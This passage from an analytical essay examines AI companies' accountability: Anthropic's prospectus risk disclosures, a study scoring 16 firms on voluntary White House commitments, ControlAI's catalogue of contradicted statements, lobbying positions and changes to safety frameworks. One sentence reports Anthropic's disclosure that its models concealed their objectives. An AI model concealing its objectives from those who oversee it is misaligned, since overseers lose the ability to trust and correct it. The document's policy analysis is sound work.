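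The contrast between the prospectus and the essays fits the incentives that legal liability creates. Anthropic had little to gain by giving investors a probability of extinction, since nobody could verify it and a lawyer might have to defend it. It had good reason to report what its models had already done. Liability can't be the whole explanation, because investors also care more about the business than the general public does. Still, the prospectus is the better place to start for finding out what has gone wrong at Anthropic, though the essays are more useful for learning what its leaders fear.

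Listing every danger to protect against lawsuits also makes a filing long. By Mills's count, the risk section has 69,800 words. The equivalent section in Facebook's (now Meta's) prospectus had 15,600. Kartik's speakers inflate the size of their claims, while here the company inflates the number of risks. An investor can learn something from Anthropic's statement that its models concealed their objectives, but hardly anything from seeing a given danger on the list.

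### Did the labs keep their promises?

A company can earn a reputation for keeping promises only if someone tracks whether it keeps them. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on safety. The government set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

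Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They then searched for documents that each company had itself published by the end of 2024, and gave it a point for each question on which those documents showed it had kept its promise.

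| | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (highest) | 83% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were the other top scorers, each with at least 60 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

A low score doesn't show that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish information, so a company that kept the other seven without publicizing it would have lost points. Secrecy is especially reasonable for security measures, because describing them might help a thief. Some of the companies hardly develop their own models, so they had few model weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that the commitments were often too vague for anyone to say what would fulfill them.

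High scores are just as hard to interpret, because the evidence consists of what companies said about themselves. The study is good evidence that, for about half of the promises, outsiders couldn't tell whether companies had kept them. In Sobel's model, a speaker stays honest only because listeners will find out if it lies, so this finding weakens the case for reputation as a safeguard. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company that already tested its models would have scored the same without making a promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence of compliance and require companies to report on it, for instance after six months.

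ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* is more hostile. It pairs what AI leaders said with what they or their companies later did. ControlAI campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, and it picked the cases to make a point. The catalogue includes no promises that companies kept, so it can't show how often they break them. The page is also out of date, listing valuations of $18.4 billion for Anthropic and $80 billion for OpenAI.

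ControlAI contrasts Altman's remark that AI going wrong could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later view that it would change the world less than people think. He may have changed his mind, and a forecaster who never did so would be less trustworthy. ControlAI also contrasts the claim that Anthropic would not work to advance the state of the art with the company's boast that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence." This contrast is more serious because, if Anthropic made that promise in those terms, it broke it.

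Several other pairs concern lobbying. ControlAI says that Amodei called for governments to require testing and auditing, while Anthropic lobbied against California's proposal to do so. It also accuses OpenAI of endorsing regulation in general while working to weaken the European Union's rules. A lab can honestly favor regulation and oppose a particular bill, and Anthropic later supported SB 53. But a lab that gains from a reputation for caution and loses from strict rules would also behave this way. A company can support regulation in general without giving anything up, so its position on a specific bill is better evidence of what it wants.

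Companies can also change a promise before they break it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's allegation that Anthropic quietly weakened its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in part by dropping a commitment to plan for pauses in development. SB 53 still allows a large developer to abandon a promise, but if it materially changes its safety framework, it must now publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
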